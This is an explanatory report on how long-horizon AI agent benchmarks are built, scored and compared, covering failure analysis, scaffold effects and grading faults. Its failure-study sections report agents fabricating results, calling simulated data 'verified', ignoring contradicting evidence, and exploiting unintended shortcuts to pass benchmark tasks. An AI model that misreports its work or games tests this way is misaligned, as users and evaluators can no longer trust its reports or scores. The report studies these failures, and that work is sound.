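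The tester can also compare the stages one by one. Suppose that in full runs the agent passes each of the first three stages 90% of the time and each of the last two 74% of the time. The product is again about 40%, and the whole residual comes from the last two stages. But the original mistake could still have happened in stage two and only shown up in stage four. To find the cause, the tester has to make one change, such as clearing the agent's history or repairing its files, and measure again.

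The measure needs many runs. With 100 trials of each stage and 100 full runs, a residual of 0.39 would have a margin of error of about 0.28 either way, by Peng and colleagues' approximate formula. With 20 of each, the margin would be 0.63, too wide to exclude zero. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a checkpoint may reveal where a bug is or give the agent a fresh time budget. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case a tester should draw no conclusion. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the whole procedure.

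The closest evidence on how earlier work affects later success comes from *ChainSWE*, a benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. In 318 of 663 failures later in a chain, the same system could fix the bug from the correct version. *SWE-Milestone* shows a larger drop, from roughly 80% or more on separate stages to 38% at best in continuous work, but part of that drop may be the ordinary compounding of failures across stages.

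Harder steps also lower success, and partial credit can help show this. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had AI assistants give instructions to a simulated person. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 85% of everyday decisions, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, but on only 20% of tasks that required step-by-step guidance, such as directing a laboratory clean-up. Guidance attempts met 32.3% of their objectives on average, including the 20% that fully succeeded, so the failed attempts met about 15% ((32.3 − 20) ÷ 80 = 0.15). Occasional slips in a long series of easy steps should have left most objectives met, so either most of the steps were too hard or an early failure blocked the rest.

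### Making tasks longer on purpose

Most benchmarks compare short and long tasks that differ in many other ways. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) instead lengthened tasks deliberately, defining length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

The study lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks, or by combining several small tasks into one. It covered more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks in all four areas, with three runs at each length.

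As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for web and robot tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. If every step had the same 90% chance of success, the overall rate would fall from 100% to 90%, 81% and 73%, losing fewer percentage points with each added step. A sharp drop after a slow decline therefore suggests that the added steps were harder or that earlier work made them harder.

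The experiment can't show which, because the researchers did not measure success on the added steps separately. The mix of tasks also changed with length, because each longer set contained all the shorter tasks plus new ones.

An AI judge then classified the failures into seven types, which the researchers put into two groups:

| Group | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process, 72.5% | Environment | Missing that a page has not finished loading |
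| | Instruction | Changing the permissions on files the user wanted left alone |
| | Planning | Deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| | Accumulated errors | Treating a failed command as successful and building on it |
| Design, 27.5% | False assumption | Relying on a database column that doesn't exist |
| | Forgetting | Buying a refurbished item after the user asked for a new one |
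| | Memory limit | Losing early notes when the history outgrows what the model can read |

The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But forgetting and memory limits account for at most 27.5% of all failures, because the 27.5% also includes false assumptions.

The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with one human was 0.84 on 40 runs, while two humans' agreement with each other was 0.61. The paper gives "3100+" as both the total number of runs and the number of failed runs, so it is unclear which total the percentages are based on. The researchers also argue that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but they tested only GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which are now several generations old.

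### Where errors enter a failed run

A label such as "planning" doesn't show when a run first went wrong. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes the Alex Turner run, looked for that point in 95 failed runs. The runs came from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming. Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

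The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent made up a fact or a result, and in 11%, it misread or ignored an observation.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. They had it but never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent, checking a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

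Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so it soon fell back into the same loop.

This last result partly follows from the study's design. The sample contains only failed runs, and the recorded error is by definition one the agent hadn't corrected by the end. The sample leaves out runs where an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded, so the study can't show how often agents recover.

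The researchers did not measure how often a person following the same instructions would agree with Claude. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59%. Claude placed the error earlier than they did in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption. It placed the error later in 11, and the researchers checked those cases by hand. Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 25 of 58 runs from one part of the source collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness issued a final answer that no agent had written.

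### Why the length of a run misleads

The 18% figure depends on how long a run continues after the error, so an error may look early partly because the run was slow to end. In the Alex Turner run, the agent spent the last 81 of its 98 actions waiting, so all its mistakes fell in the first 17% of the run. If the harness had stopped it after ten idle turns, the same mistakes would have fallen in the first 63%.

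Charts of success against realized length have the same problem, and even the direction of the slope can depend on how an agent fails. In *ScienceIDE*, Qwen's failed attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average and often used up the whole budget, while Haiku's lasted 7.7 minutes and never timed out. On identical tasks, success could therefore appear to fall with length for Qwen and rise with length for Haiku. Required length and human working time avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the agent does.

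### How good is the evidence for each cause?

Experiments give the most support to the explanation that early errors lead to later ones. *ChainSWE* changed the program that agents inherited and measured the effect. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of mistakes in a model's history while keeping its length and format the same. More mistakes lowered the model's later accuracy. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown. The problem is worse for physical robots, which may be unable to reach an object they have dropped.

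The case for lost context is more mixed. Web agents did much worse when researchers filled their histories with unrelated tasks, but better access to the history doesn't always help. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested a system that selects relevant parts of the record and organises them by requirement before each decision. They compared it with an agent that used an ordinary history:

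| Task type | GPT-5.6 Luna, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Luna, organised | DeepSeek V4 Flash, ordinary | DeepSeek V4 Flash, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trips and shopping | 10.8% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Searching documents | 62.4% | 73.5% | 68.2% | 62.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 60.3% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Average | 44.5% | 50.2% | 43.8% | 45.9% |

With the organised history, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success on planning tasks nearly doubled, but both models still failed about 88% of these tasks, so lost context is probably not the main obstacle in planning. Document search improved for one model and got worse for the other. A competing method that compresses the history cut GPT-5.6 Luna's average to 22.7%, so a poor summary may be worse than none. These comparisons come from the developers of the new system.

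On SWE-Marathon, agents passed none of the 71 runs in which they compressed their history, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Compression may not have caused the failures, because agents compress their history when a run gets long, and many of those runs may already have been going badly.

Agents check their own work poorly in many kinds of test. The 95 failed runs contain plenty of evidence that the agents didn't use, and some agents in terminal tasks stopped early, apparently because they believed they had finished. Claude judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, but nobody reran them with one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a checker with the same information as the agent added little, so asking the agent to review its own answer may not be enough.

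Vague goals probably hurt agents more in real work than in benchmarks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. But only four of the 95 failed runs began with defective instructions, because benchmark designers try to write clear ones. In all, 13 runs went wrong before any work began, ten of them because a managing agent garbled the task when passing it to its team. Comparing clear and vague versions of the same long task would give a better estimate of the effect of vague goals.

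The evidence that training on automatically graded tasks causes the gap is the most indirect. Ord points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks that a program can score, like those in METR's suite. This would explain why agents are better at writing code than at designing evaluations. But agents also get less feedback while doing work that a program can't score. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5 seemed to do worse without feedback, although its training had not changed. Training alone may therefore not explain poor results on such work.

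## How to compare success rates from different benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks can differ because of the scaffold, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the choice of tasks or faults in the grader. In experiments, each of these has changed scores by 30 percentage points or more. Kimi K2.7 fixed 49% of 45 software bugs in one scaffold and 11% of them in another. So a score of 40% on one benchmark and 12% on another doesn't show that the first agent is better or that the first kind of work is closer to automation.

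### One model in several scaffolds

The Kimi result comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*. They ran four models in four general-purpose scaffolds, with the same tool permissions and resource limits, and gave each combination four attempts at every task. These are the average success rates on the 45 bugs:

| Model | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
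| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 15.0% |

MiniMax M3 scores 31 points higher than DeepSeek in OpenCode but 6 points lower in Codex CLI. No scaffold is best on every test. MiniMax got its lowest score on software bugs with Codex CLI, but its highest, 87.0%, with the same scaffold on a test of planning with a long context. With Pi CLI, it scored only 12.7% on that planning test.

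Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from a paper's code and data, also depended on the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring about 42% compared with 51% in the standard scaffold. The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

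Scaffolds made much less difference on METR's tasks. METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a scaffold called Triframe. Neither commercial tool significantly lengthened the model's time horizon. This may be partly because companies design these tools for users who check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was there to reply.

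Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used about 30,000 runs from the leaderboard to estimate how far its rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models, it is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{T}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{S}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, $\sigma_S^2$ is the variation that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. The test has $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms for $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ but not $\sigma_S^2/n_S$, so a test with two scaffolds can rank models poorly even if it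 has thousands of tasks.

On the nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. The reliability of rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard is therefore good evidence for someone choosing a complete system, but much weaker evidence for someone choosing a model to use in their own scaffold.

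### Budget, attempts and the pass mark

A larger budget of tokens or steps helps only if the agent was running out. METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and its time horizon barely changed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, more reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But extra steps, together with demonstrations to study, roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo.

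Price is a poor guide to quality. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct but scored two points lower.

Success rates depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Zhang and colleagues compared the average success rate over four attempts with the share of tasks solved at least once in those four. The share solved at least once was higher for all 76 combinations of model, scaffold and test. On a customer-service test, for example, MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged 45.1%, but in the same runs it solved 77.5% of the tasks at least once.

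The definition of a pass can affect success rates even more. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists results from a benchmark in which agents extend a program through a series of checkpoints. The strictest score requires every test to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. A middle score excludes the earlier tests, and the most lenient counts only the core tests for the current checkpoint.

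| Model | Strict | Current checkpoint | Core tests only | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on the strict score and Opus 5.5 on the lenient one. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly three times as much and scored one to three points higher, but the two runs also used different versions of Codex.

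### Which tasks are in the test

The same model in the same scaffold can score very differently on different tests. MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI scored 30.6% on software bugs, 34.6% on command-line tasks, 45.1% on customer service and 87.0% on long-context planning. One agent produced all four scores, so a higher score on a different test doesn't by itself show that an agent is better.

Designers also choose tasks with current models in mind. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, for example, adjusted its tasks until they challenged one particular model. New benchmarks often start with low scores because a test that agents already pass is of little use. The gap between a score of 12% on a test released last month and 40% on one from two years ago may mostly reflect when the tests were designed.

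### Runs that should not have passed

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent tests. Seven had faults in how they graded results, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. For example, some requests in τ-bench's airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent using GPT-4o.

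The score an agent would get by doing nothing is the baseline for interpreting a benchmark's results. If doing nothing scores 38%, a score of 40% is weak evidence of skill. A score of 12% is evidence of real work on a test where doing nothing scores zero.

Other agents earn credit by taking a shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, had an AI judge examine 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks for signs that an agent had used information or access the designers hadn't intended. The judge found such signs in 67% of the runs on one science benchmark. Where the researchers could compare a shortcut with an ordinary attempt at the same task, the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These increases come from individual tasks where a shortcut worked, so whole benchmarks don't necessarily overstate ability by that much.

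Graders also mark some correct solutions wrong. After the CORE-Bench team corrected faulty grading and removed one task that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. Most of these faults went unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, but stronger agents found correct solutions that the designers hadn't expected and the grader rejected. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale, where developers compete over a few points.

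The same benchmark can overstate success in some ways and understate it in others. Zhu and colleagues found that faulty text matching in WebArena inflated scores by 5.2%, whereas human reviewers in an earlier study found that its grader scored agents 12 points too low on average. The two audits covered different faults and agents, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix old WebArena scores.

### Human time as a common scale

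One way to compare benchmarks is to convert each score into a time horizon. METR tried this in July 2025 with nine existing benchmarks. Most published results give only an overall percentage, so METR often had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks. On those tasks, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. METR then looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

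The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, which were doubling every two to six months. On WebArena and OSWorld, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

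The conversion can make two identical percentages look completely different. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the second-placed team in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 41.2% of its household chores. If every task in a test took a person the same time $t$, a success rate $s$ would imply a horizon of

$$h = t\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{(\ln 2)/0.6}.$$

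Task lengths of 11.5 hours for the projects and 352 seconds for the chores give horizons of about 7.7 hours and 3.9 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Almost all of that difference comes from the task lengths used in the formula. It would be a fair measure of ability only if difficulty increased with task length by the same amount in both tests.

METR found that converting success rates into time horizons sometimes fails. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, the model would still answer half the questions correctly about videos more than 1,000 minutes long. This estimate, called the 50% horizon, would mean little here, because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it. METR therefore tested GPT-4o-mini on another set of questions and measured only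 the length of the relevant parts of each video. Doubling that length lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

Counting the steps in each task doesn't make success rates from different benchmarks comparable. Wang and colleagues, who deliberately lengthened tasks in four areas, observe that a robot agent can break down after a few steps while a web agent copes with a similar number.

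### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human time altogether and estimates the difficulty of each test from the models' scores. It gives every model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. A statistical fit then chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

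Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test has a difficulty of 154 and another 170, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would have an expected score of σ(−0.4) = 40% on the first and σ(−2) = 12% on the second. The two scores would indicate the same capability.

Two benchmarks can be compared using the scores of models tested on both. If those models consistently score lower on one benchmark, a statistical model fitted to the scores assigns that benchmark a higher difficulty. A model tested only on one benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as a model tested only on the other. This works less well when few models have been tested on both.

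Hardy and colleagues give some support for pooling tests in this way. They estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Their pooled estimates also matched rankings on four other benchmarks better than a plain average of scores did (0.79 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each of those comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models, and many models ranked next to each other still had close to even odds of belonging in the opposite order.

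Models with the same success rate can be good at different tasks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench with 34.7%. According to Snorkel AI (2026), each solved 33 tasks to the required standard, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. A company whose work resembled the 42 tasks that only one or two of the models solved would have had good reason to prefer one model over another.

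The index also can't reflect work that its tests don't cover. Its two top-scoring models still fell short of Epoch AI's own standard for an employee.

### Does reliability rise with average success?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline requests from τ-bench, excluding another 24 requests with known errors. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail 20% of the time.

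One measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is the average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p$ is its success rate on each task. For a single task, five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent fails consistently.

The researchers combined this kind of consistency with measures of robustness and of how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while average success improved considerably. Several parts of it moved differently:

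- Agents coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the request.
- Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely. On GAIA, it did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Part of the lag in consistency comes from the formula. If a newer model solves a task three times in five that the old one always failed, its success rate on that task rises from 0% to 60% and its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Consistency would rise again once the model solved the task every time. Slow progress in consistency is still a problem for anyone who needs the same result each time, but it doesn't mean that newer models succeed less dependably on tasks the older ones could do.

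The study used one scaffold for each test. Its newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether the models of late 2026 are more reliable. Cost discourages repeated testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, so five runs would cost about $4,000.

### The main tests side by side

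The table gives the highest score reported above for each test. The percentages count whole tasks.

| Test | Latest score and date | Human reference | What a pass proves | Main known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5%, June 2026 | Estimated times, mostly under an hour | The repair passes hidden tests | Memorized repairs and unfair tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 89.9%, November 2026 | The original repair | The change passes hidden tests | Copied repairs and faulty tasks |
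| WebArena | 74.3%, February 2026 | 78% or 88%, by students | The answer or final state matches | Unreliable grader; agents fitted to the sites |
| OSWorld-Verified | 90.2%, August 2026 | 72%, by students new to the programs | The final state passes a script | Errors in about a tenth of tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 41.7%, second half of 2026 | Median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person | Every checkpoint passes | Developers change tasks and grading |
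| BEHAVIOR Challenge | 48.2%, 2026 | About six minutes by remote control | Every goal condition holds in simulation | Training on demonstrations of the same chores |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | Times of successful newcomers | The result reaches an automatic threshold | Few long tasks, all tidy enough to score by program |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 28.3%, July 2026 | None | At least 95% of the credit | Tasks adjusted to be hard for one model |
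| Remote Labor Index | 41.3%, November 2026 | A professional's work, median 11.5 hours | Judges think a client would accept it | Complete briefs and no contact with clients |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2–4 hours | 46%, October 2026 | Estimated times | An AI reviewer finds evidence of success | Tasks with unclear outcomes left out |

### Reading a new headline score

Take the headline "GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0". A reader who remembers that people scored 72% on OSWorld might conclude that agents have reached human level at office work. A few questions show why that would be wrong:

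1. **Does the score count finished tasks?** No, it is partial credit. Another system, Simular Sai, earned 73.0% of the credit and finished only 28% of the tasks.
2. **Which tasks did the agent attempt?** Only those that work offline. They may be easier or harder than the full set.
3. **Did its rivals have the same conditions?** Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9%, but on the full test, with some tasks and grading modified by Anthropic. The five-point gap can't show which model is better at using a computer, and neither could a larger one without the same scaffold, step limit and number of attempts.
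4. **How much could grading errors matter?** The error rate found in the original OSWorld doesn't carry over, because OSWorld 2.0 has new tasks. It needs an audit of its own before a difference of a few points means much.
5. **Who were the people?** They were students doing the much shorter tasks of the first OSWorld, so the two figures of about 72% have no connection.

The headline result shows only that GPT-6 Astra met almost three-quarters of the weighted checkpoints in a selection of long desktop tasks. Someone deciding whether to delegate such work would also need to know how many of the tasks it finished, and how often it succeeded again on a second try.
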